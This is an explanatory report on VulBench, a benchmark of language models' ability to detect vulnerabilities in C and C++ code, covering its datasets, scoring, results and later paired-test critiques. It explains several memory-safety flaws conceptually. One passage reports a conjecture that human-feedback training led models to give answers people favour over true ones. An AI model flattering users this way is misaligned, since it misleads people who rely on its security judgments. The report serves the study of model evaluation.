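# VulBench: a benchmark of language models' ability to detect software vulnerabilities

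## What VulBench asks of a model and how its data were gathered

VulBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, that measures how well large language models find security flaws in C and C++ code. Gao, Wang and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Beijing University of Technology, introduced it in *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models*, along with results for 16 language models and six older tools. They posted the paper on 21 November 2023 and revised it on 22 December. For each question, the model classifies a piece of code, either as vulnerable or not (the binary task) or by type of flaw, from a list that includes "no vulnerability" (the multi-class task).

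### Vulnerabilities and how people look for them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something it should not. Gao and colleagues give the example of a program of about ten lines. It sets aside ten bytes of memory for each of two pieces of text, `buf` and `str`, and opens a command shell if the last character of `str` is the letter "a". The program reads at most five characters into `str`, so ordinary input cannot reach the last place. But it fills `buf` with `gets`, a C function that copies in everything the user types, regardless of length. An attacker can type enough to write past the end of `buf` and into `str`, put an "a" in the last place and get a shell, which is known as a buffer overflow attack. C and C++ leave it to the programmer to keep track of how much memory each thing occupies, and many of the flaws in VulBench are mistakes in doing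 this.

Vulnerabilities in real software usually end up in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each one its own number. The other large source is capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), where contestants find and exploit flaws that the organisers have planted in small programs. Exploiting a flaw lets the contestant read a hidden piece of text, the flag, and submit it as proof. Contestants usually get only the compiled program, a file of machine instructions, so they use a decompiler to reconstruct C-like code from it. Compiling discards most of the original names and data structures, so decompiled code is full of placeholders.

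In VulBench, a language model looks for vulnerabilities by reading code without running it, as a static analyser does. Static analysers typically match code against known patterns, and they tend to raise many false alarms. Fuzzing, another long-established automatic method, instead runs a program repeatedly on randomly altered inputs and checks for misbehaviour.

### How the scoring works

The prompt asks the model to review the code, think step by step and finish with an answer in a set format. Two or five solved examples come first, mainly to teach the weaker models the format.

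To score the binary answers, let TP be the number of vulnerable functions that the model flags, FP the number of clean functions that it flags by mistake, and FN the number of vulnerable functions that it misses. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

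Precision is the share of flagged items that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable items that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower one. If 20 of 100 functions are vulnerable and a model flags 30, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.6.

F1 depends heavily on the base rate, the share of test items that are vulnerable. A model that calls everything vulnerable has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate *b*, so its F1 is 2*b*/(1+*b*). That comes to 0.33 when a fifth of the items are vulnerable and 0.67 when half are. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be respectable when a fifth are vulnerable, but when half are, a model could score higher by calling everything vulnerable.

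In the multi-class task, each flaw type has its own precision and recall. Gao and colleagues give a single figure for each model but do not say how they averaged across the flaw types.

### Why the authors distrusted existing datasets

Large collections of vulnerable code already existed in 2023. Researchers had mostly assembled them automatically, usually by finding commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that fixed a vulnerability and labeling the old versions of the changed functions vulnerable. But when programmers tidy up other code in the same commit, functions with nothing wrong with them get the label too.

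Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, measured how often such labels are wrong. From each dataset they drew 70 random items with the label "vulnerable", and two raters judged whether the label was right. Three of the datasets matter here because VulBench reuses them:

| Dataset | Where the "vulnerable" labels come from | Labels the raters upheld |
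|---|---|---|
| Devign | Commits found by security keywords, then reviewed by people | 80.0% (56 of 70) |
| Big-Vul | Commits linked from CVE entries | 54.3% (38 of 70) |
| D2A | A static analyser's warnings | 28.6% (20 of 70) |

D2A does worst, and its method explains much of that. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) describes it as the product of a differential analysis of six GitHub repositories with the static analyser Infer. The method runs Infer on the code before and after a commit and keeps the warnings that disappear, on the assumption that the commit fixed their causes. But a warning can also disappear because someone rewrote the code for an unrelated reason, and the warning may have been false to begin with.

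With samples of 70, each percentage could be off by about ten points either way, which is too little to change the order of the three datasets. The raters checked only positive labels, so the study gives no estimate of how many vulnerable functions these datasets list as safe. Gao and colleagues cite the study and one other paper for rates of correct labels "as low as 30% to 50%". That range fits D2A and Big-Vul but not Devign, where four in five labels were correct.

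Their answer was to give up size for accuracy. VulBench is tiny next to the automatic collections, and it draws on five sources:

| Source | Items | One item is | Code the model can see | Number of flaw types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF problems | 108 | a whole program | decompiled code, raw or restored by hand | 5 |
| MAGMA | 100 | a bug, with several functions | source code or raw decompiled code | 8 |
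| Devign | 70 | a function | source code | 7 |
| Big-Vul | 108 | a function | source code | 9 |
| D2A | 69 | a function | source code | 4 |

The counts add up to 455 items, of which only the 247 from Devign, Big-Vul and D2A are single functions. The rest are programs and bugs with several functions each, so VulBench contains more than the "455 functions" listed in a later survey, *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025).

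For the multi-class task each source has its own list of flaw types, and only two types are on all five lists:

| Flaw type | Sources that list it |
|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | all five |
| Integer overflow | all five |
| Null pointer dereference | all except CTF |
| Use after free | CTF, MAGMA, Big-Vul |
| Memory leak | MAGMA, Devign, Big-Vul |
| Resource exhaustion | MAGMA, Big-Vul, D2A |
| Type confusion | CTF, MAGMA |
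| Math error | MAGMA, Big-Vul |
| Race condition | Devign, Big-Vul |
| Format string | CTF |
| Divide by zero | Devign |
| Lack of sanity check | Devign |
| Improper control | Big-Vul |

An integer overflow happens when a number grows too large for the space the program gives it and wraps around, often to a small value. A use after free happens when a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and a memory leak happens when a program fails to release memory. A null pointer dereference is an attempt to use an address that points nowhere. Type confusion means treating one kind of data as another, and a race condition is a flaw that depends on the order in which two operations happen to run. Format string flaws arise when a program lets the user supply the template for printing text, which in C can expose or overwrite memory.

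These categories overlap. Devign's list, for instance, has both "buffer overflow" and "lack of sanity check", though many buffer overflows result from a missing length check. A model can give a defensible answer in such cases and still be marked wrong.

### Programs from hacking competitions

The CTF problems come from BUUOJ, an online platform, and all belong to the PWN category, in which contestants must exploit a flaw in a program. Gao and colleagues chose them as a basic test. The programs are short and contain many faulty functions. Their flaws are deliberate but resemble the memory errors in CVE entries.

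The researchers ran each program through IDA, a widely used commercial decompiler, and kept the raw output. To see how much a more readable version would help a model, they also made a second version by hand, rebuilding the data structures, giving the variables meaningful names and noting the sizes of global variables. They did not try to make this version look like the original source code, and it still contains oddities from the decompiler.

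A decompiler can also omit the code that contains the flaw, making the bug impossible to find from its output. In one example from the paper, IDA 7.6 reduced a whole function containing a branching statement from a newer compiler to a bare jump instruction, while version 8.3 recovered the separate branches.

A model receives either all of a program's functions at once or only one. For the binary task, VulBench splits every program into its functions and uses the harmless functions around the flawed one as negative examples.

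### Bugs from MAGMA

MAGMA is a collection of real bugs that its makers put back into open-source programs to test fuzzers. According to the survey, it contains 138 CVEs from nine projects; VulBench uses 100 of the bugs. A fuzzer can trigger a flaw without crashing the program, and the flaw then goes unnoticed. To detect such cases, MAGMA's makers added a "canary" to each bug, a line of code that tests for the exact condition under which the flaw takes effect. The source code also contains the fix for each bug, which a tester can switch on or off.

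Gao and colleagues used the canary and fix together to work out what was wrong with each piece of code. In one example, a function that writes the header of a WAV sound file reads one list entry for each stated loop, a repeating stretch of the recording. The canary checks whether the stated number of loops is greater than the number of places in the list, and the fix cuts the number down to that size. Without the fix, a number that is too large makes the function read past the end of the list. A canary is better evidence for a label than a commit message, because the condition for the bug is written in code. Gao and colleagues describe this bug as an out-of-bounds read, which is not on MAGMA's list of types, so presumably it counts as a buffer overflow.

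For MAGMA, VulBench also includes related functions and macro definitions, because a single function often doesn't provide enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable. The paper's example is CVE-2019-19079, a flaw in the Linux kernel. The function allocates memory, calls another function to copy data into it, and returns with an error if the copying fails, without releasing the memory. This is a memory leak unless the copying function releases the memory itself when it fails, which a reader can only check by seeing that function's code.

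### Labels reused from earlier work

For Devign, Big-Vul and D2A, VulBench uses the samples that Croft and colleagues had already checked by hand. A function counts as vulnerable if the raters confirmed that the commit repaired a vulnerability. Functions from commits that were clean-ups or unrelated changes count as non-vulnerable, as do the repaired versions of vulnerable functions.

The two rules for negative examples are less reliable than the rule for positive ones. A function whose last change was unrelated to security may still contain a flaw nobody has found, and a repaired function may contain another. Later audits of vulnerability labels provide evidence on how much this matters.

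The paper does not explain why Big-Vul contributes 108 items when Croft and colleagues sampled 70. The raters upheld 38 of the 70 labels, so the 38 extra items are probably the repaired versions of those functions. In that case, about 35% of the Big-Vul items are vulnerable. Devign and D2A, with 70 and 69 items, seem to have no repaired versions added, so about 80% and 29% of their items would be vulnerable. Because of that difference alone, a model that answered yes to everything would score an F1 of about 0.89 on Devign and 0.45 on D2A.

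VulBench's flaw types are based on whatever information was available. Big-Vul has fields for the type of weakness, a summary and a classification, but some are empty. CVE-2018-20856, another Linux kernel flaw, had no classification, so VulBench labels it "use after free" based on the weakness code and the CVE summary. The summary places the use after free in a function called `__blk_drain_queue()`, but the model is tested on a different function, `blk_init_allocated_queue`, which releases a piece of memory when an error occurs and leaves the old address in place. The later use happens in code that the model does not see.

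Devign does not label vulnerability types, so the authors took them from CVE descriptions. For D2A, they kept the types assigned by the static analyser Infer. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that all the datasets are "expertly human-labeled". People did check whether each D2A function was vulnerable, but the type of flaw came from a tool of the kind VulBench treats as a baseline. The multi-class score on D2A therefore partly measures whether a language model agrees with Infer.

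### One function, before and after

The CTF problem t3sec2018_xueba is a small program for storing notes. Here are some of the pieces of its function for adding a note, as IDA produced them and as the authors restored them:

| Raw | Restored | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub_B0E` | `add_note` | the function itself |
| `dword_202050` | `note_count` | how many notes exist |
| `&unk_202060 + 32 * i` | `notes[i].name` | the name of note *i* |
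| `qword_202078[4 * i]` | `notes[i].content` | the text of note *i* |
| `sub_AD6(..., 21LL)` | `read_str(..., 0x15u)` | read up to 21 bytes from the user |

The raw version has what look like separate variables at the hexadecimal addresses 202060, 202070 and 202078, which IDA could not merge. They are 16 and then 8 bytes apart, and the code steps through all of them 32 bytes at a time. From this a person can work out that the program has a single array of five notes, each with 16 bytes for a name, 8 for a marker that shows whether the slot is taken, and 8 for the address of the text.

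The structure makes the flaw easy to see. The name has room for 16 bytes, but the program reads up to 0x15 (21 in decimal), so the last five can overwrite the marker next to it. Both numbers also appear in the raw version, but a reader has to guess that they are related.

The authors wrote a short description of each flaw's root cause instead of pointing to line numbers. For this function, they give the size of the name field and then write that "the attacker can feed at most 0x15 bytes into `notes[i].name`", which leads to a buffer overflow.

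That is correct but incomplete. The restored code also prompts the user for the note's length and prints "Too long!" if a number exceeds 128, but the number it checks is the slot index `i`, which never exceeds 5, rather than the length. If the user enters 4,294,967,295, the program adds one and the result wraps round to zero, which is an integer overflow. The program then reserves almost no memory for the text but passes the original number to `read_str` as the limit. The check on the number of notes is also off by one, so when all five slots are full the program will write a sixth note past the end of the array. If the answer key for this function lists only "buffer overflow", a model that answered "integer overflow" would be marked wrong even though the code contains that flaw.

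Comparing the model's explanation with the written description could catch some cases like this, but Gao and colleagues left scoring explanations to future work. Their 16 models had produced far too many answers to grade by hand, and they found that OpenAI's GPT-4 did not understand vulnerabilities well enough to grade the answers instead.

A model gets full credit for the right answer, even if its explanation is wrong. In one example that the paper presents as a success, GPT-4 was given a function from the network tool tcpdump and answered "buffer overflow". It blamed a call that compares the incoming data with the text "MSG" and gives the length as 4, although "MSG" has three letters. The tcpdump developers didn't change that length when they fixed the flaw. Instead, they added a check to the comparison function that enough data had arrived to compare.

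## How sixteen language models and six older tools scored

Gao and colleagues tested 16 language models that were available in 2023. Fourteen had weights that anyone could download. These ranged in size from ChatGLM2-6B, with 6 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), to Llama-2-70B and Platypus2-70B, with 70 billion each. Vicuna and Platypus2 are Llama models that their makers trained further on example answers. The other two models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose sizes the company has not published.

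Three of the six older tools are deep-learning detectors, smaller neural networks trained to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. CodeXGLUE was trained on Devign, LineVul on Big-Vul and VulBERTa on several vulnerability datasets, so some test items may have been in their training data. The detectors don't name flaw types, and VulBench is too small to retrain them for that, so they have only binary scores.

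The static analysers have only multi-class scores. Flawfinder searches the text of the code for risky patterns, and cppcheck also analyses some of the code's meaning. BinAbsInspector works on the compiled program and needs no C code.

### Prompts, answers and repeats

Each language model answered the questions in two settings, with two solved examples in the prompt (2-shot) and with five (5-shot). The examples are written as earlier exchanges in a chat, so in the 2-shot setting the function under test is in the user's third question.

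The last line of an answer must read "VULNERABLE: YES" or "VULNERABLE: NO" in the binary task, and "TYPE:" followed by an entry from the list in the multi-class task. The scoring program reads only this line and treats an answer without one as invalid. Gao and colleagues show invalid answers in a separate column of their error charts but do not explain how those answers affect F1. If an invalid answer counts as a miss, a model could lose points for bad formatting as well as bad analysis.

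The five examples in a 5-shot prompt take up nearly 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B accept only 2,048 tokens, so they have no 5-shot scores. The researchers picked the examples at random from the datasets and do not mention removing them from the test.

Each model received every question five times, but VulBench reports only one figure for each setting, with no measure of spread, so it is hard to know whether a gap of one or two hundredths between models reflects a real difference.

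### The scores

The table shows F1 scores. For each language model, each column gives the better of the 2-shot and 5-shot results. "Real-world" combines MAGMA, Devign, Big-Vul and D2A. The static analysers ran only on CTF and MAGMA, and their scores are for whichever form of the code gave them the best results.

| Model or tool | CTF, binary | Real-world, binary | CTF, multi-class | Real-world, multi-class |
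|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.483 | 0.187 | 0.379 | 0.159 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.131 | 0.305 | 0.103 |
| Platypus2-70B | 0.364 | 0.212 | 0.234 | 0.135 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.359 | 0.133 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.340 | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.078 |
| Vicuna-13B-16k | 0.336 | 0.073 | 0.169 | 0.093 |
| Vicuna-7B-16k | 0.335 | 0.165 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.333 | 0.411 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
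| Vicuna-7B | 0.325 | 0.470 | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| InternLM-20B | 0.325 | 0.453 | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.193 | 0.155 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.309 | 0.581 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.302 | 0.555 | 0.133 | 0.089 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.294 | 0.588 | 0.189 | 0.124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.291 | 0.588 | 0.104 | 0.115 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.281 | 0.344 | 0.103 | 0.065 |
| CodeXGLUE | 0.375 | 0.429 | – | – |
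| VulBERTa | 0.354 | 0.406 | – | – |
| LineVul | 0.155 | 0.166 | – | – |
| BinAbsInspector | – | – | 0.604 | 0.011 (MAGMA) |
| Flawfinder | – | – | 0.174 | 0.064 (MAGMA) |
| Cppcheck | – | – | 0.020 | 0.096 (MAGMA) |

On CTF code, GPT-4 was the best language model at both tasks. In its better binary result, it found three quarters of the vulnerable functions (recall 0.750), but only about a third of its flags were correct (precision 0.356). On real-world code, about half of its flags were correct, but it flagged so few functions that it missed 88% of the vulnerable ones.

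The two binary columns rank the language models in almost opposite orders. The seven best on CTF code all score below 0.3 on real-world code, and the other nine all score above 0.3. Llama-2-7B, which ties for first place on real-world code, has a recall of 0.891 there and a precision of 0.463. It labeled most test items "vulnerable", which can produce a high F1 score when many of the items are vulnerable.

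### How the authors' claims compare with the scores

As Gao and colleagues write, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the best deep-learning detector, CodeXGLUE, in the binary task on CTF code, where CodeXGLUE scored only 0.375. The open models all scored below CodeXGLUE. Platypus2-70B and Vicuna-13B scored slightly above VulBERTa in the 5-shot setting, although the paper says the open models fell behind both detectors.

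The VulBench paper says that language models did worse than the detectors on real-world code. GPT-4 did score well below CodeXGLUE and VulBERTa, but it scored slightly above LineVul, and six other models (the three Llama 2 models, Baichuan2, Vicuna-7B and InternLM) beat even CodeXGLUE's 0.429 in at least one setting. The paper also concludes that the performance of all models drops on real-world code, but in the binary scores, eight of the 16 language models and all three detectors have a higher F1 there than on CTF code. The real-world set probably contains a much larger share of vulnerable functions, which would raise F1 without any improvement in detection.

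GPT-4 also had little lead in naming real-world flaw types. It scored 0.159, the same as Vicuna-33B, and in the 5-shot setting it scored 0.136, below Vicuna-7B's 0.138.

Of the 14 models tested on CTF code with both fewer and more examples, ten did better with more examples in the binary task, by at most 0.023, but 13 did worse in the multi-class task. The exception was GPT-4, whose multi-class score rose from 0.296 to 0.379. Without that rise, it would have finished behind GPT-3.5.

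Size made little difference among the Llama 2 models on CTF code. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.309 in the binary task, and the seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.291. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that better training data would help more than extra parameters, though they did not test that.

BinAbsInspector, a static analyser, scored 0.604 at naming flaw types in CTF programs, while GPT-4's best score was 0.379. Of the paper's results, this is the hardest to reconcile with its conclusion that language models, and GPT-4 in particular, outperform static analysers "especially in CTF datasets".

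The two scores may not be comparable, though. GPT-4 judged one function at a time, and most functions in a CTF program are harmless. BinAbsInspector received the whole compiled program, and the paper does not state whether the researchers scored its warnings by function or by program. Every CTF program contains a flaw, so if they scored by program, the tool was never tested on an item without one.

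The two tools' F1 scores may also have been calculated differently. BinAbsInspector's is the harmonic mean of its published precision (0.652) and recall (0.563), as expected if the researchers pooled all its findings. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 0.413 rather than the published 0.379, which suggests that its figure is an average of several F1 scores, perhaps one per flaw type. So the table does not support the claim that GPT-4 beat BinAbsInspector, but it doesn't firmly establish that BinAbsInspector did better.

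On MAGMA, BinAbsInspector's score fell to 0.011, and fewer than one in a hundred of its reports were correct. Real projects are far larger than competition programs, so a tool that scans everything has many more chances to raise false alarms. GPT-4's higher score of 0.159 isn't directly comparable because it covers all four real-world sources, and the paper's tables give no MAGMA figure for GPT-4.

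### Whether more information helped

Gao and colleagues also varied what the models could see. They report these comparisons as charts of average F1:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| CTF: raw or restored decompiled code | Restored code helped GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Falcon-40B and Vicuna; few models got worse |
| CTF: one function or the whole program | GPT-4 stayed about the same, GPT-3.5 got worse and most open models improved |
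| MAGMA: one function or all the related ones | Almost no change |
| MAGMA: source code or raw decompiled code | Almost no change |

The first result is consistent with the models using names and structures as human readers do. Restoring the code did not help the pattern-matching tools. Flawfinder's F1 fell from 0.174 to 0.136, and cppcheck's from 0.020 to 0.016.

The gains from seeing a whole program are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues conclude that context helps even when the flaw is inside one function, but they do not specify whether a model that sees the whole program is still judged on a single function. If it is judged on the program, the right answer is always "vulnerable", and a model that tends to give that answer would score higher without understanding the code any better.

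The MAGMA results are surprising because real flaws often depend on code in other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that the related functions add a lot of irrelevant code, which makes the flaw harder to find. Alternatively, the models may have performed too badly for any help to show in their scores. A model that answers "no vulnerability" almost regardless of the code will do so for both source code and decompiled code.

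Later work suggests that context does matter for better models. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that tests on isolated functions lead to wrong conclusions about what models can do. They built a set of 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs and tested 13 models. They report that, with enough context, the best models reached an F1 of about 0.7 on important flaw types. Both the models and the test items differ from VulBench's, so the higher scores can't be attributed to context alone.

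A model can sometimes supply missing context from memory. In one of the paper's examples, a function connected with V8, Google's JavaScript engine, calls another function and then deletes its own object. GPT-4 answered "use after free", reasoning that the called function might keep a reference to the object. Gao and colleagues credit this answer to knowledge of V8 and note that a model unfamiliar with the project would need to see the called function. But GPT-4's answer is conditional, and the same warning would apply to almost any function that calls another and then deletes its own object.

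### Patterns in the errors

For eight of the models, Gao and colleagues charted each one's answers for each type of flaw in CTF, MAGMA and Big-Vul. GPT-3.5 mostly got the CTF items right but tended to answer "no vulnerability" on the other two datasets. Vicuna and Platypus2 also defaulted to "no vulnerability" in uncertain cases.

GPT-4 made a different mistake on real-world code, often reporting null pointer dereferences and memory leaks that were not there. Such flaws often depend on code outside the function. The false alarms are surprising because GPT-4 flagged very little in the binary task. Perhaps the list of possible flaws in the multi-class prompt made it more likely to report one.

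Llama-2-70B kept answering "buffer overflow" on CTF code, whatever the flaw was. Llama-2-13B answered roughly at random, slightly favoring "use after free". On MAGMA and Big-Vul, these biases were stronger, and Baichuan2 and InternLM had similar ones.

Gao and colleagues blame human-feedback training, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. They suggest it taught these models to favour answers people like over true ones when they could not judge the code. Their evidence is that Vicuna and Platypus2, which learned from example answers instead, leaned towards "no vulnerability".

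This is a conjecture, and the experiment did not test it in isolation. The models differ in many other ways, including the data their makers used for later training. OpenAI also used human feedback to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did best on CTF code and did not fixate on one flaw type there. The two Llama 2 models had the same kind of human-feedback training but behaved quite differently from each other. A proper test would compare one model's answers to the same questions before and after that training.

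On CTF code, the models recognised integer overflows almost every time and did fairly well on format strings, but most struggled with type confusion. Gao and colleagues think that type confusion is rarer in training data and more often spans several functions. They were surprised by how well Llama-2-70B detected race conditions in Big-Vul. Big-Vul probably supplies only about 38 vulnerable functions, spread over nine flaw types, so that result may be based on only a few examples.

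### Three functions in detail

The paper's example of a CTF success is `delete_name`, a function from a program that keeps up to 20 names in a list of pointers (memory addresses). The function releases the chosen name's memory, clears its slot and moves every later pointer down one place, but it never clears the last slot. If the list was full, the last two slots then point to the same name, and deleting that name through one slot leaves the other pointing to released memory.

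GPT-4 correctly answered "use after free". Gao and colleagues write that it identified the two pointers to the same memory, but its printed answer doesn't mention them. Instead, GPT-4 wrote that the function moves each pointer "without checking if a1[v0 + 1] is NULL". Moving a null pointer is harmless, so the check would not fix anything.

GPT-4's answer on tcpdump's `beep_print` has a similar problem. The function passes the text "MSG", a length of 4 and the incoming data to a comparison function, `l_strnstart`. GPT-4 blamed the length of 4 and warned of reading past the end of the data if the data's length is less than 3. But in an older version of Sharpe's *print-beep.c* (2000), the tcpdump file that contains both functions, `l_strnstart` already stops if the packet's stated length is shorter than the text to compare.

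The real flaw is that tcpdump may have captured only part of a packet, leaving less data in memory than the stated length suggests. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2017-13010*, places the over-read in `l_strnstart`. The repaired version of Sharpe's file checks how much data tcpdump captured and keeps the 4.

Read generously, GPT-4's answer refers to the amount of data in memory, which is close to the real flaw. Changing 4 to 3 wouldn't fix it, because a shorter capture would cause the same problem, as would the six other comparisons in the function. Within `beep_print`, the actual fix only adds an argument to each call, and nobody could confirm the flaw from that function alone.

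The third function, `findvararg`, defeated every model. It belongs to the programming language Lua, and Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, list Lua among their target programs, so the item probably comes from VulBench's MAGMA portion. Lua functions can take extra arguments, which debugging tools refer to by negative numbers. The calling function, `luaG_findlocal`, turns the number positive and passes it on:

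1. An ordinary request for extra argument −2 becomes 2. `findvararg` checks that 2 is no greater than the number of extra arguments, then works out where that argument is stored.
2. A standard 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648, which C calls `INT_MIN`, to 2,147,483,647. Negating `INT_MIN` should give 2,147,483,648, which is one too large to fit, so in practice the result wraps round to `INT_MIN` again.
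3. `findvararg` now has a hugely negative number where it expects a positive one. The check looks only for numbers that are too large, so this one passes.
4. The function subtracts one, which overflows again, and uses the result to compute an address far outside the stored arguments.

OSV's *CVE-2020-24370* (2020), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives `getlocal(3,2^31)` as a call that crashes Lua in this way. *Fixed bug* (Ierusalimschy, 2020) repaired the flaw by passing the number on without negating it and rewriting the check to expect a negative value.

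The models were nearly perfect on integer overflows in CTF programs but did not do as well on this one, which Gao and colleagues say even experienced security researchers would find challenging. A model needs to see both functions, because one does the negation and the other contains the inadequate check. The paper prints them together but does not specify whether the models saw them that way.

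## What checks of the labels and the scoring show

VulBench's tables give enough information to estimate how much of each F1 score comes from finding flaws and how much from simply flagging a lot of code. Gao and colleagues did not make this comparison, so this report calculates the base rates and false-alarm rates below from their published precision and recall.

### What a model would score by flagging everything

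The paper doesn't state the base rate *b*, but it can be estimated from the several models that came close to flagging everything, because a model that flags everything has a precision equal to *b*. On CTF code, Llama-2-70B had a recall of 0.993 and a precision of 0.173 in the 2-shot setting, and Baichuan2 had 0.972 and 0.170 in the 5-shot setting, so about 17% of the CTF functions are probably vulnerable. On real-world code, the models that came closest were Baichuan2 (recall 0.936, precision 0.450) and Llama-2-7B (0.891 and 0.463), which suggests a base rate of about 46%. The labels that VulBench took from Croft and colleagues would make 114 of the 247 functions from Devign, Big-Vul and D2A vulnerable, which is also 46%.

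With these base rates, flagging everything would score 2*b*/(1+*b*), or about 0.29 on CTF code and 0.6 on real-world code. On CTF code, GPT-4 scores 0.483, well above the baseline, while Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2 score about the same as the baseline. On real-world code, no model or tool in the paper beats the baseline, and the highest score is 0.588.

The same figures give the false-alarm rate, the share of clean functions that a model flags. Out of *N* functions, a model with recall *R* catches *bRN* vulnerable ones. If its precision is *P*, each correct flag comes with (1−*P*)/*P* wrong ones on average. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1−*b*)*N* clean functions gives

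$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{bR(1-P)}{P(1-b)}$$

| Model and setting | Code | Vulnerable functions flagged | Clean functions flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 5-shot | CTF | 75% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5, 2-shot | CTF | 69% | 29% |
| Llama-2-70B, 5-shot | CTF | 99% | 90% |
| GPT-4, 2-shot | Real-world | 12% | 10% |
| InternLM-20B, 5-shot | Real-world | 46% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B, 2-shot | Real-world | 89% | 88% |

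On CTF code, GPT-4 could tell vulnerable functions from clean ones, though with many false alarms. On real-world code, it flagged vulnerable functions hardly more often than clean ones, and the other models did little better. In 28 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt, precision on real-world code was between 0.43 and 0.51, close to the 0.46 that random flagging would give. F1 scores on real-world code ranged from 0.063 to 0.588, mostly because some models answered "vulnerable" more often than others. This also explains why the two binary rankings are almost the reverse of each other.

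These are rough estimates, because the published scores appear to be averages over subsets of the data. For example, LineVul has a precision of 0.619 and a recall of 0.187 on CTF code. Those would give an F1 of 0.287, but the paper lists 0.155. The real-world subsets probably have very different base rates, so GPT-4's two-point gap on real-world code could be zero or several points. Its CTF figures are more reliable, since its precision and recall match the published F1.

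### Paired tests

To stop a model from scoring well by flagging everything, a benchmark can show it a vulnerable function and the repaired version, and give credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme found that detectors with up to 70% accuracy on ordinary tests could not tell the two versions apart. PrimeVul, a dataset that Yangruibo Ding and colleagues released in 2024, includes such pairs in its scoring, and several later benchmarks have done the same.

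Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, compared the two kinds of score on the same answers. They gave seven models pairs from six sets, one of which they pooled from several sources, and ran another 61 open models on the pooled set alone. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted. Here are some of the results on 1,000 pairs from the pooled set:

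| Model | Correct pairs | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.524 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models but got only 11.1% of the pairs right. It flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the repaired ones. Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order) with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions. F1's rank correlation with the share of pairs the model got right was 0.16, and the 95% interval included zero.

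The share of correct pairs should also be compared with random guessing. A model that flags each function at random with probability *p* gets *p*(1−*p*) of the pairs right and reverses just as many. At *p* = 0.5 that is 25% correct, and 65 of the 68 models scored lower. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. By that measure Claude Opus 4.8 (15.8 points) is ahead of the much smaller Qwen3-8B (9.5), although Qwen3-8B got more pairs right. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

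The models were not answering at random, though. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than they would have by guessing independently. They seem to have reacted to the code that the versions share and mostly ignored the few lines that differ.

VulBench also uses repaired functions as negative examples, but it scores every function separately. A model that flags both versions gets one hit and one false alarm, and can still earn a respectable F1. Gao and colleagues do not report how often a model got both versions right. The Big-Vul portion probably contains 38 such pairs, so anyone with the models' answers could calculate that rate for it. If a model got both versions right in 15% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way.

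On another benchmark, PrimeVul, GPT-4 got 12.9% of pairs right in 2024 when prompted to reason step by step, according to Cichoń and Dmitruk. The seven models they tested themselves scored between 7% and 18% on a sample from PrimeVul. The setups differ, but these scores don't show the large improvement that readers might expect after two years of progress.

Having another language model judge each analysis, instead of reading the line with the verdict, changed the median model's share of correct pairs by only 0.1 points. But three models often wrote their verdicts in a different format, and a method that accepted more formats changed their results by 3 to 10 points. VulBench also relies on a fixed answer line, so it could misscore models that format their verdicts differently.

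### Whether the code contains usable information

Low paired scores could mean that the models are poor at this task or that the functions don't contain enough information. To investigate, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a function. In six open models, the written verdicts ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one 50% to 57% of the time, with ties counted as coin flips. The probes did so 81% to 82% of the time.

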